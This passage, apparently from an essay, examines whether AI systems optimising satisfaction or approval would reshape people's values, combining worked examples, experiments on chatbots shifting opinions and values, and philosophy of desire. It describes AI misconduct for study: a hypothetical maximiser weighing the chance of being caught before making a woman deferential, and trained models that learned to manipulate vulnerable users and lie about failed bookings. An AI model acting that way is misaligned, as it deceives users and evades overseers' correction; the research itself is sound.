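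The variance also depends on how one counts the options. Armstrong points out in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that it can change when options are distinguished by details nobody cares about, such as the colour of ink in a proposal. A designer could therefore change which values the AI instils just by describing the same choices in more detail.

Armstrong prefers to scale each utility function by the gap between what a random policy and the best available policy would achieve. If the random policy scores 0 and the best scores 100, every set of values yields 100 a year when the AI follows the best policy for it. All three rows of the table then tie on yearly score, and the woman's current values come out ahead by 200 or 300 because they need no transition. Of the three scales, only this one removes the AI's incentive to change her values.

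The scale relies on a "random policy", which Armstrong concedes in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* is not all that well defined. It goes out of date if the designers fix it today and the AI later becomes much better at satisfying contented people, because contentment will then yield more than 100. It also makes values tie only for one person at a time. If Chris and Dorothy each score 100 for what the AI could do when serving them alone, their conflict keeps the total below 200, so the AI can still gain by giving Dorothy a taste for dominoes.

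None of these methods can handle a want that every option satisfies equally, such as the preference that 2+2=4 or the wishes of a perfect yes-man. The scores for such a want have no spread, so rescaling them would mean dividing by zero. MacAskill and colleagues leave these scores unscaled, which is harmless in their setting because a theory that is indifferent between all the options cannot affect the choice. But an AI choosing what people will value would use the unscaled score, so it would instil the yes-man's wishes if that score happened to have been set at 1,000.

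We could instead compare how intensely people feel about things, as Tomasik prefers when asking what matters in itself. Shulman and Bostrom object that methods giving every mind an equal say ignore psychological features like intensity, and might give a thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. If the AI measured intensity, contentment with little would be a much less attractive target, because contented people may not feel strongly about anything. The AI would do better by making people long for something easy to provide, such as a lit lamp, as intensely as other people long for their children.

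### When the target is hard to reach

Even on an agreed scale, the values easiest to satisfy may be hard to instil. Shulman and Bostrom expect that radically changing how much pleasure a human brain produces would require surgery or elaborate drug treatment, and would risk destroying the person's identity or other things we value in human nature. They think designing new minds would be easier. An AI whose objective counted new minds as well as people already alive might therefore leave humans as they are and fill the world with minds whose values are easy to satisfy, such as a liking for red buttons.

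People may also resist having their values changed. Suppose the woman in the worked example would switch the AI off if she discovered its plan to make her a yes-man, leaving it with a score of zero. Over thirty years, the plan scores 2,700 if it succeeds, and leaving her alone scores 1,800. To maximise its expected score, the AI would attempt the plan only if the chance of discovery were below one in three. The risk of being caught therefore gives the AI a reason for restraint, but that reason weakens as the AI gets better at avoiding notice.

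Wants about the real world prevent some kinds of cheating. Tomasik wants to actually reduce suffering, not just feel as if he had. If the AI is scored on whether suffering actually falls, it can't satisfy him with a pleasant illusion, but it can still try to get rid of the want, as Alice's assistant did. Another of Tomasik's examples is a grandfather whose dying wish is to leave his fortune to his favourite grandson. If the objective counts the wishes of the dead, the AI has to make sure the grandson gets the money, because it can no longer change the grandfather's mind.

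A wish not to be altered, which Carroll and colleagues would like future models to include, seems to protect people more directly. How well it protects them depends on how long the AI counts it. Suppose the woman objects so strongly to being changed that the AI loses 1,000 points when it changes her, after which she no longer minds. The AI then needs a horizon of more than thirty-two and a half years to gain from changing her, up from less than six. If it instead loses 50 points in every later year, whether or not she still objects, instilling contentment yields 45 points a year and instilling deference yields 50. Leaving her alone yields 60, so the AI gains nothing by changing her at any horizon.

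## What experiments show about AI systems shifting people's values

The woman whom an AI makes content or deferential is invented, as is Bob, but researchers have begun to measure how conversations with chatbots change real people. Their results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI systems change people's opinions, for example about a new tax. The second is that they change people's values, for example how much weight someone gives to ambition when making decisions. The third, which the argument about maximisers predicts, is that AI systems will change people's values because doing so raises the systems' scores.

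### Opinions, preferences and words

Plenty of evidence shows that AI can change people's opinions. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people wrote about a contested issue with an assistant that favoured one side. Their attitudes shifted towards that side, and warning them about the influence did not prevent this. The paper also cites work in which long conversations with a chatbot durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, though a person can give up such a belief without changing their values.

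Changes in preferences can be just as hard to interpret. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect also held among people who had originally asked for a human.

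In a 28-day trial with 981 people, run with OpenAI, the same researchers found that daily conversations with ChatGPT moved people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is a lasting change in whom people want to confide in, though it may be a change in means rather than in what they value. In the short experiments, people found the chatbot more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected, so someone who already wanted comfort may have learned of another place to get it.

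People also pick up a chatbot's words. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" unusually often, and Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched 824,634 podcast episodes of mostly unscripted talk for it and similar words. They used other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release to estimate how often speakers would have said "delve" without it. In science and technology podcasts, actual use was about 44% above that estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. It later fell to 15% below the estimate, after the word had become known as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models had largely stopped using it.

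The researchers also ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change how a particular person speaks, which the podcasts cannot show. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly used only one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People can evidently pick up habits from an AI without knowing it. But a change in word choice is not a change in values, and Yakura and colleagues leave open whether more consequential habits of thought spread in the same way.

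### Values after a ten-minute conversation

Rahman and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether ordinary chatbots change values. They recruited 200 American adults, who each read three real dilemmas, one after another, and wrote advice for the person facing each. In all three, personal interests conflicted with obligations to others. In one, for example, somebody has to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner likes where they live now.

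After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in a different part of a standard values questionnaire developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Each question describes a person who considers something important, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 to 6. The researchers had split the questionnaire into three parts so that nobody had to answer the same question twice, and had checked with another hundred people that the parts gave similar results.

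The questionnaire sorts values into four groups. Openness to change (independence and novelty) and self-enhancement (achievement and power) make up what Schwartz calls personal focus. Conservation (security and tradition) and self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature) make up social focus. The main measure was the average for personal focus minus the average for social focus, so a higher score means that someone gives personal interests more weight relative to social ones, regardless of how highly they rate values overall.

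Nobody used AI for the first or last dilemma. A group of 150 participants discussed the second for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. The researchers told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and help people reason, without recommending a decision or promoting any values. The remaining 50 saw the same screen but could not type, and read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. This control matters because answering questions about values, or reading text from an AI, might by itself have affected the answers.

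All four groups began slightly on the social side. After the second dilemma, those who had talked to a chatbot had moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal focus than the control group. In standard deviations, the effect (d) was 0.37 for Gemini, 0.46 for Claude and 0.51 for ChatGPT. Deliberate attempts to change people's reported values by naming or challenging particular values also typically have small to medium effects, but these chatbots were not instructed to change anything.

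Nearly all of the change was in self-enhancement values. Participants rated achievement and power higher but hardly lowered their ratings for concern for others. So the chatbots made ambition more important to people relative to their other values, but did not make them noticeably more callous.

After one more task, which typically took about six minutes, the difference from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero. About a third of the gap closed because the control group itself drifted towards personal focus, and the rest closed because the chatbot users moved back.

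By the end, however, chatbot users differed less from one another than people in the control group did in how strongly they favoured some values over others, although they had not become more alike in which values they favoured. This difference was not clear straight after the conversations, and it arose partly because the control group had become more varied.

A shift that disappears by the next dilemma hardly counts as a change in values, which are supposed to hold across many situations. Rahman and colleagues describe it as changing which values are active during a judgement, without changing the person's deeper ranking of them. Even a temporary shift may matter, because it can affect a lasting decision. If talking to a chatbot about a job offer makes ambition weigh more than usual, and the person accepts ten minutes later, they will still have the job after the effect fades.

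The experiment leaves the cause of the shift uncertain. People who talked to a chatbot spent about 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma and had to think actively about it, which might shift their priorities by itself. No group talked the dilemma through with another person, so perhaps any conversation would have had this effect. The researchers suggest that commercial chatbots reflect the individualistic outlook of the Western societies that produce much of their training material. All three chatbots did move people in nearly the same direction. But if participants were absorbing that outlook, one might expect those who reused more of their chatbot's words and ideas to shift more, and they did not.

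The direction of the shift also makes the maximiser explanation unlikely here. An AI trying to make people easy to satisfy would have reason to make them less competitive, but these chatbots led people to rate achievement and power higher. No one rewarded the chatbots for changing the participants' answers, either.

### Moral judgements two weeks later

A chatbot instructed to persuade produced a much longer-lasting effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and four with another that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot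 argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above 5, and for severity if they had rated it below 5.

Where the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation. When 47 of the participants returned two weeks later, the average was 6.81. Among the 26 participants who had scenarios where it argued for severity, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 straight after the conversation and to 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings of the scenarios from the neutral conversations showed no significant change. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they probably didn't notice the persuasion.

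However, the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one next time anyway, so the ratings might have shifted without its arguments. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this because ratings for those scenarios already averaged close to 5. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but the sample is small, and a repeat in which the chatbot sometimes argued away from the middle would be more convincing.

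It is also doubtful that these were changes in values, despite the paper's title. Someone who comes to see a particular promotion as less wrong may have become less committed to fairness, or she may have accepted an excuse for the manager. If her commitment had weakened, she would presumably also want to punish the manager less. But the conversations that argued for leniency had no significant effect on how much punishment people wanted, and those that argued for severity increased it only at the two-week follow-up.

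This helps to explain why one effect lasted two weeks and the other a few minutes. Teng's participants heard arguments about particular cases and later rated the same cases again, so they could have remembered an argument or their own previous answer. Rahman's participants heard no arguments for any value, and each questionnaire followed a new dilemma. Deliberate attempts to change values can have longer effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, without AI, whose effect on people's reported values was still detectable four weeks later. No study has yet had a chatbot try to change people's values and then measured those values across many situations for months.

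### Weeks and months of use

Most people use chatbots repeatedly, so a single conversation may be a poor guide to chatbots' influence. Even if each conversation shifts someone's values only slightly, the shifts could add up to a large change over a year, unless each one fades completely before the next conversation.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day randomised trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a summary of the user's answers to a long personal survey, and some had no personal information. Changes in how close people felt to the AI, and how useful and competent they found it, came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and how much they disclosed,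 but the trial did not measure their values.

The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), lasted about a year. It surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with artificial characters, and 439 of them completed a second survey. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, which the researchers connect with less human contact. They adjusted statistically for the many people who dropped out, but they could not randomly assign people to a year of companionship, so unhappiness may have led some users to rely on their chatbots. This study did not measure values either. Commercial chatbots also have objectives other than well-being, whereas a successful well-being maximiser would raise well-being.

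### Whether the score is the cause

To show that an AI changes people because doing so raises its score, researchers have to vary the score and see whether the AI's behaviour changes with it. So far they have done this only with simulated people.

In a 2022 recommender simulation by Carroll and colleagues, each user had a taste that could shift over time. Users tended to adopt tastes they expected the recommender to serve well, much as someone in a town with only one kind of restaurant might come to like its food. Some tastes also made users' choices more predictable, which let the recommender get more engagement from them, so a far-sighted recommender pushed users towards those tastes.

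The researchers then changed the score to count both engagement and how well the recommendations suited each user's original tastes and the tastes the user would have developed with a random recommender. With this score, the far-sighted recommender shifted users much less. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, while the score by original tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21. The users followed the same rules in both cases, so the change of score caused the difference. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the incentive can work as the theory predicts, but not that it does so with real users.

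Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested language models in a similar way. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had trained it to behave safely. Another model played the users and gave Llama's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama to earn more approval, and within a few rounds it was behaving harmfully. It told users that it had booked their flights when the booking had failed. It also encouraged simulated users who wanted to take drugs, because they approved of encouragement.

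In a more realistic version, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity looked no worse than before the training. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop this, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. With filtering, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of their trips.

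When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence of why the model gave that encouragement. But it suggests that a model can express concern for people's well-being without serving them.

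These models learned to manipulate users because doing so raised their scores, but they did not learn to change anyone's values. The simulated drug user already wanted drugs, and the model learned that agreeing with him earned a higher score. Its easiest strategy was to find users with weaknesses it could exploit, rather than create new ones. The model came closest to changing users in a scenario where they were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. It learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to try it, and those who did had a good experience and rated the model more highly afterwards. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic, and even here the model influenced what users did and believed rather than what they valued.

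Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has studied real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". A conversation had this potential if it might distort a user's beliefs, lead them to make value judgements that were not authentically their own, or lead them to act against their own values. For value judgements, a severe case is a user who systematically hands moral questions to the AI, for instance by telling it that they trust no other ethical guidance.

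Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Milder cases were more common in personal matters, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. This is weak evidence that no value judgements were distorted, because the method could detect such a distortion only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, which a user whose values had changed completely would have no reason to do.

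In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, partly because these signs often included regret. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average. A developer who trained a model directly on such ratings might therefore reward it for misleading people, as long as those people never found out. However, the ratings do not show how the same users would have rated a reply that left the judgement to them.

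Besides raw ratings, developers often train a new model using scores from a preference model, a program that learns to predict which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial conversations designed to get Claude to take over the user's judgement. They generated 32 replies for each conversation and examined which ones the preference model scored highest. Selecting replies by score did not change the share of disempowering replies much. So this preference model did not strongly encourage taking over people's judgement, but it did little to discourage it.

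### The missing experiment

No experiment has tested the full claim on real people. A full test would need two versions of an assistant, one trained to keep its users satisfied over many months and the other trained on a score that it could not raise by changing their values. Researchers would assign people to the two versions at random, measure their values beforehand, and measure them again some time after taking the assistant away. They would also need to check whether the first group's new values were easier to satisfy than their old ones, as the theory predicts.

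Such an experiment would be expensive and, if the theory is right, would harm the people in it. Williams and colleagues give cost and ethics as reasons for using simulated users. Even with simulated users, they could not properly test the far-sighted systems that the theory is mainly about. Training models over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with training on one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

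These studies also trained their systems on engagement or approval, not on a measure of how well people's lives were going. It is still a matter of argument whether a system trained on such a measure would pursue the pleasures, easily satisfied wants or listed goods that the different theories of well-being imply.

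## Are people better off when their wants are made to fit the world

If someone ran the missing experiment and found that an AI had given its users new wants that were easier to satisfy, it would still be unclear whether this had harmed them. A maximiser that gives people such wants succeeds if they are better off with wants that fit the world. Otherwise, its objective leaves something out, and its designers need to know what.

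Philosophers have argued about this since at least the early 1980s, usually without machines in mind. Most of the argument concerns the desire-fulfilment theory, according to which a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want.

### Why the answer might be yes

The philosopher Chris Heathwood, a leading defender of the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, holds that one life is better for someone than another if it contains a greater balance of satisfied over frustrated desires. Where the desires came from doesn't affect this balance. If a man longs for a yacht, we could give him one or replace his longing with an equally strong desire for the rowing boat he already owns. By this formula, both would benefit him equally. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, calls this the problem of prudential neutrality, though someone who accepts the formula may not consider it a problem.

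*Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz, 2023) distinguishes the proactive view, on which we can benefit people by giving them new desires that are satisfied, from the reactive view, on which we can benefit them only by satisfying desires they already have. Dietz gives several reasons for the proactive view. A friend who introduces you to a dish you come to love has plausibly done you some good, although you had never wanted it. Someone who cares about almost nothing seems to be missing something. And if giving a person a craving she can never satisfy makes her life worse, it would be odd if giving her one she can satisfy did not make it better.

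Another argument starts from the death of a newborn baby, which is bad for the baby because it loses a life that would probably have been good. But a baby has no desires about adulthood. If a life is good because desires are satisfied in it, most of what the baby loses must come from satisfying desires it would have acquired later.

There is also an argument that creating wants in order to satisfy them can do good. Suppose a woman spends an evening with someone she loves in a room that smells of roses, and stays fond of the scent afterwards. A friend who brings her roses does her good. All wants come from somewhere, so if satisfying a newly created want did no good, nobody could help anybody. Suppose also that whoever filled the room with roses did neither right nor wrong by creating her fondness. Then one person can create a want harmlessly and another can do good by satisfying it. It seems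 arbitrary to deny that a single person could do both.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that creating the want is harmless. Repaying a loan is good once you owe the money, but borrowing money and repaying it the next day leaves you no richer. If a want resembles a debt, creating and satisfying it might leave the woman no better off. Defenders of the argument object that a baby arrives with a lifetime of wants, so the comparison would imply that being born does even a happy child no good. Any unmet wants would make its birth a harm.

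Changing people's wants sometimes seems right even to those who dislike the idea. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke describes Ann, a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents might reasonably try to interest her in painting or sport. Years later, Ann wants to honeymoon in the mountains and her husband wants the sea. They can afford only one holiday and want to spend it together, so one of them has to change preference if both are to be happy. But Ann presumably also wants to be good at something and to enjoy her honeymoon. The new preferences help her satisfy these older ones, so her story supports the reactive view about as well as the proactive one.

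### Parfit's addict

Derek Parfit gave the best-known objection in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if it goes unmet for an hour. He will supply you with the drug for life. The injections give no pleasure and have no side effects, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

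Most people would refuse Parfit's offer, and would regret the addiction if he injected them anyway. But the regret might be much weaker than the cravings. Suppose that satisfying each day's craving counts for 5 and each day's regret for −1. The addict then gains 4 units a day, or 1,460 a year. Anyone who measures well-being by adding up desires has to conclude that the injection made her better off.

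Parfit's solution was to stop adding up separate desires and count only "global preferences", which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, even after taking the morning cravings into account, so on his view the drug does not make your life better.

Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, thinks Parfit's addiction example fails. Parfit held that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. The addict strongly wants her injection and knows when she is getting it, so on his account she should enjoy it. The word "addiction" also suggests damage that Parfit has ruled out. Without that damage, the drug resembles morning coffee. The addict still wishes she were free of it, but Heathwood compares her to someone whose severe religious upbringing has left her disapproving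 of innocent pleasures. It would be best for that person to lose the disapproval, but if she can't, she should enjoy the pleasures and put up with the disapproval.

These replies weaken the example considerably, but a variant in Li's *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons* avoids some of them. Mary has never tried a certain drug and knows that she would crave it every morning if she did. Her dealer will tell her whether he can supply it free for life or whether it will be too expensive for her. Li stipulates that an unmet craving would not feel unpleasant. If Mary could not afford the drug, a friend would have a reason to warn her against it, but a free supply alone would hardly be a reason to start. Li concludes that we have reason to avoid desires that would be frustrated, but no reason to acquire a desire just because it would be satisfied.

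Li finds the same pattern in beliefs. Jane can buy a book about how much a cloud weighs, which does not interest her, and she knows she will believe whatever it says. She has a reason not to buy the book if it is wrong, but no particular reason to buy it even if it is right. The parallel suggests that our reaction to the drug is more than a prejudice against drugs, though Li accepts that people may reasonably disagree about a craving that never hurts.

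People's rankings of whole lives can change too, which is a further difficulty for theories that rely on them. Parfit's addict goes on regretting her addiction. If the drug also removed her regret, she would come to rank the addicted life first, and a theory based on her new ranking would count that life as better for her. Zinke makes a similar point about people who want nobody to tamper with their wants. Someone trying to maximise satisfaction would change that preference first. Changing it would frustrate it only if it forbade interference with any preference, including itself, and even then that would be one frustrated preference against many satisfied ones.

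### Rawls's charge and Barry's answer

John Rawls objected to what the proactive view would do to a person's character. In a 1982 essay he argued that people who accepted it would be "ready to consider any new convictions and aims", and would abandon their attachments and loyalties whenever this promised greater overall satisfaction. He called them bare persons. A bare person might be a devoted socialist and a loving father, but would give up either commitment if another way of life promised more satisfaction.

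In his reply, *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989), Brian Barry accepted, as Dietz explains, that Rawls's charge would be right if the aim were to have as many satisfied desires as possible. But he thought it more plausible that what is good is satisfying the wants a person actually has. Adapting a slogan about population ethics, he said one could be "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". On this view, the socialist has no reason to take up an easier cause.

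Barry's answer agrees with the usual view that the world should match our desires, not the other way round. Changing a desire to match the world therefore looks like cheating, much as it would be cheating to paint a fence green to win a bet that it is green. Dietz also quotes the philosopher Connie Rosati on someone whom hypnosis or indoctrination has led to care about new things. Rosati says these things do not suit her, because she has been "made to fit them".

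Barry's slogan is hard to turn into a theory of well-being. Dietz imagines a hypnotist who makes a woman want a copy of the medieval poem *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, giving her the book now seems to benefit her. A bystander who knows about the hypnosis in advance could also benefit her by ordering the book so that it arrives in time. So her new desire has to count once she has it, and even before then when the bystander is deciding whether to order the book. But if it counts, a hypnotist who creates the desire and then buys her the book seems to have benefited her too.

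Dietz considers several solutions. If we ignore all future desires, the bystander's order does the woman no good, and neither does saving money for an old age she does not yet care about. If we ignore desires with the wrong kind of cause, the book does her no good even when she longs for it. We could instead ignore a desire only when judging the person whose choice determines whether it exists. The hypnotist would then get no credit for creating the desire, but the bystander would get credit for satisfying it. However, this implies that the woman's life is going well from one person's point of view and less well from another's, which is a strange thing to say about well-being.

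The philosopher Dale Dorsey avoids some of this by asking what someone has reason to do for her own sake, rather than how well off she is. On his view, she has such a reason only if the action would promote what she wants independently of that action. The same rule could apply to people acting on her behalf. The hypnotist would then have no reason to create the desire but, once it existed, would have a reason to buy the book.

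Dorsey's rule is clear, but he also accepts that a person with more satisfied desires is better off, so the rule sometimes advises people, for their own sake, against what would make them better off. In his example, a man can pursue his dream of Olympic success, with mixed results, or take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be a terrible tragedy. Dietz replies that, if so, the natural conclusion is that the pill makes the man worse off.

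### If satisfied desires add nothing

Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism avoids the puzzle about the book. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Fehige argues that having a satisfied preference and not having that preference at all are equally good. As Dietz recounts, he asks us to imagine painting the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. It is hard to believe that we have done Kate a favour. On Fehige's view, an unsatisfied desire is bad for a person, and satisfying it only removes that harm. The hypnotised woman benefits from getting the book because her desire would otherwise be frustrated.

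Suppose someone has 100 equally strong desires, 90 satisfied and 10 frustrated. If we subtract frustrated desires from satisfied ones, she scores 80. Fehige counts only the frustrated ones, so his score for her is −10. Adding a thousand satisfied desires about the colours of trees raises the first score to 1,080 and leaves the second at −10. Removing her ten frustrated desires instead raises both scores, to 90 and 0. If we also remove the other ninety, the first score falls to 0, while the second stays at 0, its maximum.

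On this view, a person who wanted nothing would be as well off as anyone could be. Fehige accepts that a perfectly satisfied life is no better for someone than never having been born, and that a life with any frustration is worse. Dietz adds that the view gives up much of what made Barry's answer attractive. Barry wanted us to care about what a person wants, but Fehige's score depends only on how much frustration she has, and we can reduce her frustration without giving her anything she wanted.

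In *Absent Desires*, Handfield (2011) proposes a less pessimistic alternative. He argues that having a satisfied desire and not having that desire are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal either. If they were exactly equal, offering Kate a free biscuit with her pill would make taking the pill the better choice, but if they are incommensurate, it need not.

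### Arneson's pill

Parfit's addict keeps everything she had before, which may be why her case is so hard to judge. Richard Arneson, by contrast, imagines being married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone then offers him a pill that would immediately remove all these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. If he took it, he would satisfy far more of his desires over his lifetime.

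In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, Michael St. Jules changes the desire the pill creates to a passion for reading about science, so that the result does not seem degrading. He adds that Arneson's life is already happy and fulfilling. The pill makes Arneson happier still, but he leaves Sam and everyone else so that he can read. St. Jules thinks this would be worse for Arneson if Arneson prefers to keep his attachments. He is troubled that the proactive view makes every attachment replaceable by anything that yields more satisfaction.

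One reply is that people are often wrong about what is good for them. A child who refuses to go to the dentist ignores the pain she will feel next year, and we rightly overrule her. Perhaps Arneson is ignoring the joy he would take in reading. St. Jules answers that the child will feel that pain whatever she thinks now, and will then wish she had gone. If Arneson refuses the pill, he never gains the passion for reading that would make him wish he had taken it.

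Another possible reply is that the pill would benefit Arneson but we must not force it on him, because consent matters or because people who tampered with one another's minds would lose all trust in each other. St. Jules agrees that these are good practical reasons, but he doubts that they explain enough. If the pill were better for Arneson, it would be puzzling why we should be so anxious, for his sake, to stop someone else from secretly giving it to him.

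A third possibility is that we cannot compare the two lives because the desires in them are too different. Arneson says that if a friend took such a pill by accident, we should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. On this view, we have no reason to recommend the pill to the friend or to hide it.

Heathwood accepts the uncomfortable answer that people can be better off when their wants are made to fit the world. In his version, a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them all. Heathwood thinks you would be better off accepting, though he would refuse the offer himself and does not think refusing is irrational. He leaves open what makes refusal rational. Dietz suggests that people may have reasons to be true to themselves which have nothing to do with well-being. But a large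 enough gain in satisfaction would outweigh those reasons.

I think a better explanation is that Arneson wants Sam to flourish and wants to share his life with Sam, and does not love him just as a means to having satisfied desires. Voorhoeve points out in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that loving someone includes wanting to go on loving them, and that a person who ranked preferences by how easy they were to satisfy could not be committed to any person or cause. A score that counts only satisfied desires leaves out what those desires are for, so it does not fall when a pile of journals replaces Sam.

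### Wanting whatever happens

Taken to its limit, the proactive view implies that people should want everything to be exactly as it is. *The Desire Machine* presents a thought experiment in which minor brain surgery makes a person want whatever actually happens. She returns to the real world and is delighted by all of it, but because she never wants anything to be different, she stops trying to do anything and becomes lethargic. Unlike users of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which simulates any life they like, she is not deceived about the world, so a defender of the desire theory cannot object that her desires are only apparently satisfied.

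The paper argues that the slippery slope towards the machine starts with a harmless idea. Someone who could acquire a desire either to go to Mars or to take up woodworking seems to have more reason to choose woodworking, because she can do it. But if desires that are easier to satisfy are better, then desires that the world has already satisfied are best of all.

Requiring new desires to fit coherently with old ones would rule out the machine's sudden transformation, but it would also rule out the normal changes of growing up, since few adults' desires are a coherent extension of what they wanted at five. It would also permit Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia, which fitted well enough with his other desires.

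The paper's own solution is that desires, like fears and beliefs, can be fitting or unfitting. Fear is fitting if the thing feared could harm you, and a desire is fitting if its object is worth wanting. Well-being is then the sum of a person's satisfied desires, each weighted by how fitting it is. The paper concludes that someone who leaves the machine wanting every injustice in the world is worse off, because satisfying those desires adds nothing to her well-being.

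Weighting desires by how fitting they are is not enough to support the conclusion, however. Zinke imagines a similar machine that gives people strong preferences for trivial facts, such as that the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, if it did. Suppose each of these desires has a fittingness of 0.001, while an ordinary person has 40 satisfied desires with a fittingness of 0.9. The ordinary person scores 36, but someone with a million dinosaur desires scores 1,000. The machine would therefore still make people better off unless trivial desires count for exactly zero or there is a limit to how much they can add up to. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, argues that such desires are a problem for desire theories in general, which need some principle for adding desires up.

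The paper also concedes that its solution gives up part of the desire theory, because a person's desires alone no longer determine what is good for her. What is worth wanting can still vary between individuals. Dog food, for example, is worth wanting for a dog. But somebody has to judge what is worth wanting for each individual, much as somebody has to decide what goes on an objective list.

### Wants that shrink to fit poor circumstances

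People often change what they want in response to limits on what they can have. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. A girl whose village has no school may stop wanting to learn to read, and be quite content. If we measure her well-being by how well her desires are satisfied, the lack of a school seems to have done her little harm.

A preference can count even if it is adaptive. Ann adapted too, when she gave up on becoming a pop star, and most people think this was good for her. If adaptation itself were the fault, we would have to disapprove of her change as well as the girl's. We would also have to ignore what the girl wants now. Suppose she wants a goat. Dietz's point about the hypnotised woman applies to her too, because getting the goat makes her better off, whatever shaped the desire.

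Some philosophers, including Jon Elster and Luc Bovens, distinguish deliberate adaptation from adaptation that the person doesn't notice. This does not separate the two cases well, because Ann's parents may have steered her towards painting so tactfully that she never noticed, while the girl may have deliberately decided to stop wanting a school that nobody was going to build. Donald Bruckner's test is whether the person endorses the change on reflection, but the girl might also endorse hers if she believed that a school was impossible.

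The circumstances seem to matter more. Voorhoeve allows that oppression or an unduly limiting environment might discredit a person's later view of her own welfare. The girl lacked a school that somebody could have built, whereas nobody could have given Ann a good voice. Zinke suggests a rule that reflects this difference, which is to satisfy people's existing preferences where possible and change them only where it is not. The rule would protect the girl as long as her government could not call the school impossible merely because it was expensive. But Zinke doubts that anyone who values only satisfied preferences can justify the rule, because its appeal depends on something else, such as respect for people's autonomy.

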